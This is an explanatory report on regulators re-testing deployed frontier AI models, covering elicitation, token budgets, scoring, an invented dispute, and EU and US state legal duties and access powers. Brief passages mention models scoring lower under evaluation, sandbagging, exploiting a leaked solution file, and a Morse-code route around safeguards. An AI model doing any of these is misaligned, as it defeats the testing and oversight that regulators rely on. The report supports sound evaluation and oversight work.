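# Regulator re-testing of deployed AI models as proof of what developers' tests missed

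## What a re-test is and how two tests of one model can disagree

A re-test is a government body's test of an AI model that the developer has already tested and released. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They usually publish the results in a "system card" or "model card". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also evaluates advanced models, as does the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called CAISI from June 2025 and since renamed CAISSI. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

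A re-test may find an ability that the developer did not report, perhaps because the developer tested badly or because the regulator tried harder. Where the law requires developers to test their models properly, a finding of violation can depend on which of these happened.

*The Elicitation Game*, a paper on methods for uncovering hidden abilities, mentions numerous cases in which people drew new abilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. One of their examples is a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until the system was on the market.

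### The parts of a test

A dangerous-capability test needs tasks, software that lets the model attempt them, limits on each attempt, and a scoring rule. In cybersecurity the tasks are often "capture the flag" exercises. The tester hides a short string of text (the flag) inside a computer system with a security hole, and the model has to find the hole, get in and hand over the string. A program compares the string with the right one, so nobody has to judge the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK AISI suite of 71 such tasks, with five independent attempts at each.

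A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that repeatedly prompts the model for its next step, passes its commands to a real command line, shows it the output and keeps its notes. A bad scaffold can make a capable model fail. For example, if the scaffold discards old notes when they get too long, the model may spend the rest of the attempt repeating things that already failed.

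Each attempt also has a token budget, which is the number of tokens the model may use before the test stops it. Tokens are the short chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the tested model reads, writes and reasons through. Counted this way, the budget runs out quickly, because a model working in a scaffold typically re-reads its history at every step. If that history averages 50,000 tokens, fifty steps use 2.5 million. An attempt that hits the limit counts as a failure, even if the model was one command away from the flag.

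Two tests can also disagree because they handle repeated attempts differently. Models behave differently from run to run, so testers try each task several times. They can then report the average success rate or "pass@k", which counts a task as solved if any one of k tries succeeds. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any task in a suite on any single try. Its average score is 20%, but with five tries its expected pass@5 score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If instead the model always solves one fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, both rules give 20%. Readers therefore can't tell from a score of 20% alone which rule the testers used or how the successes were spread across tasks.

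Finally, somebody has to say what score would be worrying. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's own framework, or a rule, demands stronger protection. Developers tend to write these thresholds in words. OpenAI's *path to astra*, a post from shortly before the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model, gives two conditions for the "Critical" level of cyber capability, either of which is enough:

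- The model can find previously unknown security flaws of every severity, and build working attacks on them, in many well-defended critical systems with no human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Neither condition specifies a percentage, so a developer has to choose a score on a particular test suite to stand in for the condition. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability of concern. A developer might state, for example, that a score under 40% on a suite rules the capability out, but that threshold means little without a specified budget and scaffold.

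### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute's July 2025 post *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some common techniques: prompting the model to plan or to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, generating several answers and picking the best, putting the model in a scaffold, and having several copies of it criticise one another. Testers can also train the model further on the kind of task in question. If they skip techniques that would have mattered, they fail to measure some of the model's real ability, which is called under-elicitation.

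A low score is therefore hard to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues compare the usual tight budgets to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, who may fail only because time ran out. McCaslin and colleagues complain that readers of developers' reports often can't tell whether a low score comes from the model's limits, weak elicitation or safeguards that nobody tried hard to get around. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep users away from a dangerous ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have scored lower under evaluation than elsewhere.

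A high score is much easier to read. If the model captured the flag, then it can capture the flag.

The asymmetry is simple enough to write down. Let S(m, p) be the average score that model m would get under test procedure p if someone ran the test very many times. For safety purposes, the interesting quantity is the best score that some relevant group of people could get out of the model:

C(m) = the maximum of S(m, p) over all procedures p in a set P

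Here P is the set of all procedures that those people could afford and carry out. For any p in P, S(m, p) is at most C(m). No tester tries every procedure in P, so a tester's score gives only a lower bound on the capability C(m).

C depends heavily on P. A lone criminal and a state intelligence service would get different values of C from the same model, and UK AISI's post makes a similar point about how malicious actors differ in skill, subject knowledge and computing power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of developers' risk policies, quotes one policy that ties the resources spent on elicitation to those available to the actors in each threat scenario. The graders liked the connection but wanted to know what resources the company had in mind. Their complaint seems right, because "enough elicitation" has no definite meaning until the company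 specifies those resources.

The lower-bound idea needs two qualifications. First, a score can come out too high, for instance when the model finds a solution file left in the test environment, or when testers tune their prompts on the same tasks whose results they report. Tuning on the reported tasks is common enough that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government evaluators, recommends splitting the tasks beforehand: a few to explore with, most of the rest for tuning, and typically 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. Second, a score from a procedure outside P sets no lower bound on C. If a tester does something to the model that no attacker could do, the score describes the model but isn't evidence of what attackers could get from it.

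### An invented dispute

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a suite of cyber-attack tasks, allowing 2.5 million tokens per task, and the model scores 20%. The threshold for stronger protection is 40%, so the developer concludes that the model doesn't need it, reports the score, and releases the model.

Eight months later, a regulator runs the same suite and gets 55%. It allows 50 million tokens per task, uses a newer scaffold, and tests a helpful-only variant, which is a version of the model that does not refuse requests, used to measure ability without safeguards. The regulator says the developer should have found this, but the developer says it tested the model properly.

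The company and the regulator are made up, but the parts of their test set-ups are ordinary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists helpful-only variants, tools and agent software among the set-up details that developers report.

The developer's 20% and the regulator's 55% can both be correct, because they come from different procedures. If the regulator's procedure belongs in P, the developer's mistake was to infer from "20% on our test" that "this model is below the 40% line". *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim with no description of the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration.

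The second thing to see is that the regulator changed three things at once, on top of the eight months that had gone by. So the 35-point gap could have come from any of the following, or from several of them together:

- The developer tested carelessly, with a broken tool or an obviously weak prompt, and missed what a competent team would have found for the same money.
- The regulator put in more effort, and twenty times the tokens let the model finish attacks that the developer's budget had cut off halfway.
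- Somebody invented a better scaffold or prompting method during those eight months, which the developer could not have used.
- Chance moved the scores, since models vary from run to run even when the tester sets the randomness control to zero.
- The model changed, because the developer updated it under the same name or because one of the two tests ran on a compressed or misconfigured copy.
- One side had deeper access than the other, such as permission to train the model further or to read its hidden reasoning.
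- The regulator took away the safeguards, so that tasks the ordinary model had refused became tasks that the helpful-only variant attempted.
- Somebody scored the test wrongly, through a bug in the grading program or by giving the model credit for cheating.

Some of the more mundane items on this list occur in practice. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on September 22 because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The same card warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. The International Network's guide warns that two companies hosting the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities. It tells evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate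 any large discrepancy, to catch faults in their own set-up. A regulator that gets 55% should probably make this check before it accuses anyone.

A difference in safeguards between the two tests may reflect the developer's carelessness or the regulator's unusual access. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, scores what a model knows separately from how well it resists misuse, because neither score determines the other. A model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. If the developer tested only the ordinary model, some of its 80% failure rate may have been refusals, so the 20% success rate would not cleanly measure ability. Which explanation applies depends on whether the developer had a helpful-only variant it could have tested, and on what the threshold was meant to cover.

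### Three views of the 55%

People who look at a result like this tend to go one of three ways.

On one view, the regulator's score proves a breach, because the developer's job was to find out what the model could do and its tests missed a capability the model had. The number of tokens the regulator used doesn't matter on this view, because an attacker might use as many.

On another view, the higher score shows only that the regulator put in more effort. A longer and better-funded test is always possible, so a tester with more money and eight more months of research was likely to get a higher score. If that is enough for a violation, then nearly every developer is in violation, and a regulator could show it by spending enough money.

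The remaining view is that the score proves a breach only when someone can compare it with a fixed protocol, meaning a test procedure that specifies the tasks, budget, scaffold, number of runs and scoring in advance. If the protocol's budget was 2.5 million tokens, and the regulator repeats the test on the same version of the model and gets 55%, the developer has much to explain. If the regulator gets 55% only at 50 million tokens, the developer followed the protocol. Scientists in other fields do something similar when they preregister a study by writing down the method before they collect any data.

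The disagreement is over P in the formula, the set of procedures whose results the developer has to answer for. People who think the score proves a breach include in P whatever a capable attacker could do. People who think the score reflects only effort doubt that P has any natural boundary, and advocates of a fixed protocol want the boundary written down before the test. That is hard in practice because there isn't yet much agreement on what to write. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, opens by saying that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

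## What the law requires of a developer's tests, and when falling short is a violation

The law partly determines which procedures belong in the formula's set P, the procedures whose results a developer must answer for. To fine the developer in the invented dispute, a regulator must name a legal duty and prove the developer broke it. The 55% figure is strong evidence of a breach under some kinds of duty and nearly useless under others.

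### Three kinds of duty

A duty to reach a result is the strictest kind. A courier that promises delivery by Friday breaks its promise if the parcel comes on Monday, however hard the driver tried. A duty of reasonable care requires only what a competent person would have done, so a doctor who misses a tumour on a scan may still have met that duty if most careful doctors would have missed it too. A duty to follow a stated procedure applies whatever the outcome, so a pilot who skips the checklist has broken the rule even if the plane lands safely.

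If the law required the developer to know before release whether attackers could get more than 40% out of the model, the regulator's 55% would come close to proving a violation. The regulator would still have to show that its test had no faults, that real attackers could have used the same procedure, and that the result was possible at release. If somebody invented the scaffold needed to reach 55% six months after release, perhaps nobody could have got that result on release day, and the developer's belief was true when it acted on it.

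Under a duty of reasonable care, the 55% figure shows that there was something to find, but the regulator still has to show that a competent team would have found it at the time. This requires evidence about the developer's conduct, such as how the company chose 2.5 million tokens and whether anyone read the failed attempts. The re-test mostly gives the regulator a reason to ask for that evidence.

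If the developer's duty was to follow a stated procedure, the regulator compares that procedure with what the developer did. If the procedure specified 2.5 million tokens and the developer used 2.5 million, the developer complied, whether the model scores 55% or 95% in the regulator's re-test. But if the procedure specified a helpful-only variant and the developer tested the ordinary model, the developer broke the rule, even if the model also scored 20% in the re-test.

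None of the laws below requires a developer to guarantee that its tests found everything. The EU's rule is mostly a duty of care with a demanding standard. The American state laws mostly require developers to follow procedures they wrote themselves and to tell the truth about their models.

### The EU standard

The EU AI Act puts its main testing duty on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to a European Commission Q&A.

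Article 55(1)(a) requires these companies to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, to identify and reduce systemic risks. The provision covers how to test and for what purpose, but it doesn't list capabilities that the tests must find, so a regulator can't prove a breach just by pointing to a capability the tests missed.

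The requirements that protocols be standardised and that they reflect the state of the art can also conflict, and Article 55 doesn't rank them. A protocol becomes standardised when people agree on it and stop changing it for a while, but the state of the art in elicitation can change within months. The developer in the invented dispute could argue that it ran a standard suite at a standard budget, and the regulator could reply that better methods were already public.

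Paragraph 1(b) gives the regulator another possible argument, because it requires companies to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks without mentioning protocols. A regulator could argue that a company that put its model at 20% never assessed the risk of a model at 55%. The dispute would still be about whether the company's assessment was good enough, and the regulator would have less legal text to judge it against.

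Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. That month CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. In Appendix 3.2 of the chapter, which covers elicitation, signatories commit to using "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by scoring low on purpose (sandbagging). Examples of what to adjust include the amount of computation used during the test, scaffolding, tools, prompts and further training.

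It then sets two minimum requirements:

- The developer's elicitation must match what the relevant "misuse actors" could do, meaning the people who misuse the model in the developer's own risk scenarios.
- The test must match the way people are expected to use the model, for example with an equivalent scaffold and tools. The developer has to consider products planned for this model, and also known products built on similar ones.

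The requirement to match misuse actors turns much of the invented dispute into an argument about figures. Suppose tokens cost $3 per million on average. One attempt would cost $7.50 at the developer's budget of 2.5 million tokens and $150 at the regulator's budget of 50 million. A criminal gang could easily spend $150 on a target worth robbing, so a developer whose scenarios include such gangs would struggle to defend the smaller budget as a match. The developer might answer that an attacker pays for one target while a tester pays for the whole suite. A suite of 71 tasks with five attempts at each would cost about $2,700 at the developer's budget and about $53,000 at the regulator's. The second figure is twenty times the first, but it isn't much for a company that trains frontier models.

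A lot depends on which misuse actors the company included in its scenarios. Under the Code, the company drafts the "appropriate" scenarios itself, so it helps set the boundary of P that the regulator will later hold it to. Elsewhere in the chapter, Samwald and colleagues are more exact about outsiders who might try to steal a model. They define a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Appendix 3.2 has no such figure for people who misuse a model. A regulator could borrow the €1 million description by analogy, but the developer could fairly object that it belongs to a different part of the Code.

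It may be easier to check whether a test matched the model's expected use, because the evidence is often on the developer's own website. If the developer sells a coding agent that routinely spends 20 million tokens on a job, the regulator could show, without running the model, that customers already use it with eight times the token budget of the developer's cyber test.

### What "state of the art" adds

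Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given time. A signatory therefore can't defend a test by showing that every other company tested the same way, because the whole industry could be behind the state of the art. In many areas of law, by contrast, following industry custom is decent evidence of reasonable care.

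The definitions include no method for finding the forefront on a particular date. A regulator could look at what other developers had already reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out the requirements of Appendix 3.2 alongside eight companies' reported practices, which include flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If another company had reported flexible token limits in 2025, a rigid limit of 2.5 million tokens in 2026 would call for an explanation. This comparison covers only what companies chose to publish, though, and the real forefront may be in unpublished work that the developer couldn't have copied.

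The high standard has one exception. A recital to the chapter (an introductory clause that helps readers interpret the rest) allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A weak test might be enough for a model that fails even the easiest tasks. But a score of 20% against a threshold of 40% doesn't look conclusive, especially if the model failed many tasks because it hit the token limit.

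Other parts of the chapter give the regulator things to check that don't depend on any re-test. Appendix 3.4 requires the developer to give its testing team:

- enough computing budget for long runs and repeat runs;
- enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that could artificially lower the score;
- access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only variant if one exists;
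- enough time, for which the authors suggest at least 20 business days in most cases.

If the developer in the dispute had a helpful-only variant and kept it from its own testers without good reason, it would have breached Appendix 3.4 regardless of the regulator's result. The 55% result would help to show that the breach mattered.

The Code also allows for proper tests missing things. Under Measure 4.1, a developer must leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must take account of possible under-elicitation and of how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This counts against treating every higher re-test score as proof of a breach, since no margin would be needed if a proper test always found the maximum. The regulator would do better to ask why the developer thought 20 points was enough room for error than why it got only 20%. If the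 developer's last two models had each gained 30 points after release, it would need a very good reason for choosing a 20-point margin.

The eight months in the invented dispute also matter because Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues list more computing effort at the time of use, new tools and materially better evaluation methods among the possible grounds. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities haven't changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

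This suggests that the regulator should judge the original test by the methods that existed when the developer ran it. If a later scaffold could make that test inadequate, there would be little point in listing better methods as a reason for an update. But under the same provision, a developer that tested well in January, saw a much better scaffold in May and had done nothing by September may have broken its commitment in the summer. The 55% would then be better evidence that the report was out of date than that the launch test was bad.

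### What signing the Code does for a developer

The European Commission, in its questions and answers, describes the Code as guidance that creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

The main benefit of signing the Code is a simpler relationship with the AI Office. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which accompany the Code, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. It may also count commitments under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Companies that don't adhere to the Code have to demonstrate compliance in another way, such as a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the Code's.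 The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

Signing the Code doesn't make a developer immune. Samwald and colleagues note at the start of the chapter that even following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission's guidelines distinguish the Code from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Complying with a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning that a regulator starts by assuming the company has met the duties the standard covers. Following the Code gives no such presumption. In principle, then, the AI Office could accept that a developer did everything in Appendix 3.2 and still find a breach of Article 55. Such a case would be awkward to bring, because the Commission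 and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have both confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

Signing the Code also carries some risk, because a signatory accepts a definition of "state of the art" that goes beyond best practice, along with a list of what its testers should have had. A company that hasn't signed can argue from scratch about what the term means in Article 55. If the developer in the dispute had signed, the regulator could more easily name what the developer did wrong.

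### Why a fine needs more than a score

A company can fall short of Article 55 without being liable to a fine. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, consolidated to July 27, 2026, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". Those words precede the list of four grounds for a fine and apply to each. One ground is infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, which include Article 55. The others are failing to answer requests for information properly, failing to carry out measures the Commission requested, and failing to give access for an evaluation.

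To fine the developer for inadequate testing, the Commission would have to establish roughly the following:

1. The company was the provider of a model with systemic risk, and the duty already applied. Models that came onto the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission's power to fine began on August 2, 2026.
2. The company tested the model in a particular way, with a known budget, scaffold and model version.
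3. The state of the art at that time required something better.
4. The company fell short on purpose or through negligence.

A score of 55% alone doesn't prove any of these. It has some bearing on the state of the art, because it suggests that something the developer left out made a difference. But the regulator changed three things at once, so it can't yet tell which omission mattered or show that the developer could have avoided it.

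Article 101 doesn't define negligence. EU data-protection law also makes fines depend on fault, and the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it didn't know which rule it was breaking. If the Court reads the AI Act the same way, a large developer that publishes its own research on elicitation could hardly claim ignorance of ordinary methods. An internal message showing that a manager refused an engineer's request for a larger token budget to keep the launch date would be far more damaging than the regulator's extra 35 points.

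Misleading the Commission may be easier to prove than bad testing. If the AI Office formally asks for all the model's cyber results, and the developer sends the run that scored 20% but leaves out an internal run that scored 45%, the developer has supplied incomplete information, which is one of the grounds for a fine. The Commission would not have to establish what the state of the art was, but it would still have to show intent or negligence.

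The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply, and the company would produce its test logs at that stage. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

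The requirement of fault is in the article on fines. The Commission has a separate power to request safeguards or even a recall, so a re-test could lead to stronger safeguards on a model whose developer did nothing wrong.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models. DLA Piper's law firm briefing *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from an audit requirement in Illinois. Law firms disagree about the laws' combined effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. For testing requirements, "de facto national standard" seems the more accurate description.

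California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with the framework. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

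New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to SB 53, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general enforces it, as with SB 53, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for its heaviest duties and requires public transparency reports for new frontier models. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Levi and colleagues explain that developers must from then on hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

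None of this creates a general duty to test at the state of the art. Under SB 53, the company describes its own approach and then has to follow it, so it can comply with a minimal testing plan as long as its framework covers the required topics. It can also change the framework, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. The Illinois audits don't remove this weakness because they check that companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An auditor could catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but would have less basis for objecting if the promised test was weak.

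In the invented dispute, a state attorney general would start with the developer's framework. If the framework promised at least 10 million tokens per attempt, the developer's own records of a 2.5-million-token test would prove a violation without any re-test. If it promised only "rigorous evaluations", even a score of 55% might not show that the developer broke it. If it promised to match well-resourced attackers, the re-test could help show what such attackers can get from the model. Unfortunately, this means a company takes on more legal risk by writing a precise framework than a vague one.

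The ban on false statements works differently, because the regulator compares its result with the exact words that the developer published. The developer might have written any of these:

- "The model scored 20% on this suite, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt."
- "The model cannot carry out serious cyber-attacks."
- "We tested the model with the strongest elicitation methods available."

The sentence about the 20% score stays true whatever the regulator finds later, although it could mislead readers if the developer knew of a much higher score and did not disclose it. A sound re-test at 55% may show that the sentence about what the model cannot do was false. The claim about the strongest methods concerns the developer's conduct, so to disprove it the regulator needs to know which methods existed at the time and which the developer used.

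California's SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so proving a statement false wouldn't be enough to show a violation. Reasonable care therefore still matters, even though the law has no general standard for testing. A developer that wrote that its model "cannot" do something, based on one tightly limited run, would have to explain why that statement was reasonable. It would have much less to explain if it had written that the model "did not, in our tests", even if those tests were equally poor.

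The defence also weakens once the developer learns of the re-test. At release, the developer may honestly have believed that the model couldn't carry out serious attacks. After the regulator has sent it the 55% result and the transcripts of successful attacks, the developer would find it much harder to repeat that claim in good faith in its next transparency report.

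## Who can compel access to a model for a re-test

The regulator in the invented dispute tested a helpful-only variant, which ordinary customers can't get. Either the developer provided it voluntarily or the regulator had the legal power to demand it.

A regulator can run some re-tests without compelling access. It can pay to use the developer's API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send prompts to the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, the regulator can download them and run the model on its own computers. But a customer of a closed model gets it with the safeguards on, at a limited speed, and under terms that may forbid hacking exercises. The developer can also watch the whole test. The power to compel access therefore matters most for closed models, and for the versions and records that developers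 keep from their customers.

The EU can compel access to a model for a re-test, but it hasn't announced any use of that power. The US federal government and the UK test models, but only with the developers' agreement.

### The EU procedure

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity, all backed by fines: requesting information, evaluating a model, and requesting measures.

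Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand technical documentation, reports on the model and other compliance material. In the hypothetical dispute, these records might settle more than a re-test would, because they would show what budget and scaffold the developer's team used, how many attempts ran out of tokens, and whether the company had a helpful-only variant at the time. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

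The AI Office may invite the developer to a "structured dialogue" about its internal testing and safeguards before asking for access to the model, but it doesn't have to. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the office called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool, and that it may turn to its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

The re-test itself comes under Article 92. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board and must have one of two grounds for an evaluation:

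- It wants to assess whether the developer complied with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement.

Judging compliance and investigating a risk call for different tests. To judge compliance, the office would want to know what the developer's team could have found, so it would probably repeat the developer's test on the same version of the model and then change one thing at a time. To investigate a risk, it would want to know what attackers could get from the model today, so it would use a large budget and the best scaffold it could find. A score of 55% from the risk investigation could be a good reason to demand stronger safeguards but poor evidence that the developer tested badly.

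Article 92 doesn't stop the office from relying on both grounds at once, and it doesn't expressly forbid reusing the result of a risk investigation in a compliance case. A developer that receives such a result should therefore look at how the office ran the test, whatever ground the office gave for it.

If the office seeks a re-test on the compliance ground, the developer can argue that it already answered the office's questions with its logs, so the information was sufficient and the office has no basis for an evaluation. A full answer to an information request thus offers some protection against a re-test, but not if the office is investigating a systemic risk.

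Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to request mitigation measures when an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission could in principle fine a developer for inadequate testing based on documents alone, but it needs an evaluation to request mitigation because of a serious and substantiated concern. A re-test score of 55% could support such a concern even if nobody had the regulator's scaffold at release, because attackers can use that scaffold now.

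Nobody knows yet how much evidence makes a concern "substantiated". One run at 55%, scored by a grading program that nobody had checked, would raise a serious concern but probably not a substantiated one. Repeated runs with readable transcripts of successful attacks would be much harder to dismiss.

A case can also end without a finding. If the developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to close an investigation without a formal finding of infringement. A dispute like the invented one could easily end with the developer agreeing to add safeguards and test its next model with a larger budget, without a decision on whether the original test broke the law.

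### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but leaves much unspecified. Most of the detail is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on August 10, 2026.

When the Commission demands access, its decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a deadline. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (response time) and throughput (how much text the service can handle in a given time).

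Throughput could determine whether a re-test is possible, because a developer could grant access but ruin the test by providing a slow account. At the regulator's budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would use up to 17.75 billion tokens. Processing them would take about four months on an account limited to 100,000 tokens a minute, and about 30 hours on one that allowed 10 million.

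The possible access goes far beyond what a customer gets. It may include:

- the model's weights and source code;
- internal access, and access to the computers that host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially impedes" an appropriate evaluation. An account too slow for the planned test would surely count as such a constraint, and a filter that blocked the Commission's cyber-attack prompts might too.

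The Commission can compel only access that is appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If it only wants to repeat the developer's published test, the developer could object that an API is enough and that copying the weights to another building creates a security risk. The Commission would have a better case for demanding the weights if it wanted to train the model further.

It's less clear whether the Commission can make a developer build something it doesn't already have, such as a helpful-only variant (a version trained without refusals), because a duty to provide access doesn't obviously require that. But a regulator with the weights could probably train the refusals out itself. Separately, the kind of access affects the score, which matters a lot when somebody compares the regulator's 55% with the developer's 20%.

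The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they had contracts with the developer under test or any other in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert. These rules are sensible but may be hard to satisfy, because the companies best at testing frontier models often get that experience by working for the developers. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess such models.

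Even before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It still needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears, on first examination, to show a breach. The 55% might therefore carry more weight here than in a final decision. It would still have to be evidence of a breach of some duty, so a frightening score on its own shouldn't be enough.

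### Checking a test without a log

The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes a re-test much harder for the developer to check.

A developer that saw the test tasks could train its next model on them. It could also recognise the Commission's account and serve it a more cautious version of the model, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

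But people also use logs to find mistakes in a test. Suppose that in three of every ten successful attempts, the model copied the flag from a solution file the testers had accidentally left accessible. If those attempts were counted as failures, the regulator's score would fall from 55% to 38.5%, just below the 40% threshold. Someone would have to read the transcripts to discover this, because the score alone wouldn't reveal it.

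The developer can't see the Commission's file until the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. After that, access works roughly as follows under the European Commission's rules:

- The developer receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed.
- A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the developer hires, can see the documents on the file without redactions. They can't be the developer's employees, and they can't pass on what the documents contain.
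- In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document even for these outsiders, if disclosure would do too much harm to whoever supplied it.
- The right of access doesn't cover the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel.

The developer's ability to check the re-test could then depend on whether the transcripts count as "internal documents", which the regulation doesn't define. If the preliminary findings mention the transcripts, the developer should receive them, perhaps with redactions. If the findings mention only a summary report with the 55% figure, the Commission might argue that the raw transcripts are internal. The regulation allows the Commission to disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, but this helps the Commission more than it helps a developer looking for errors.

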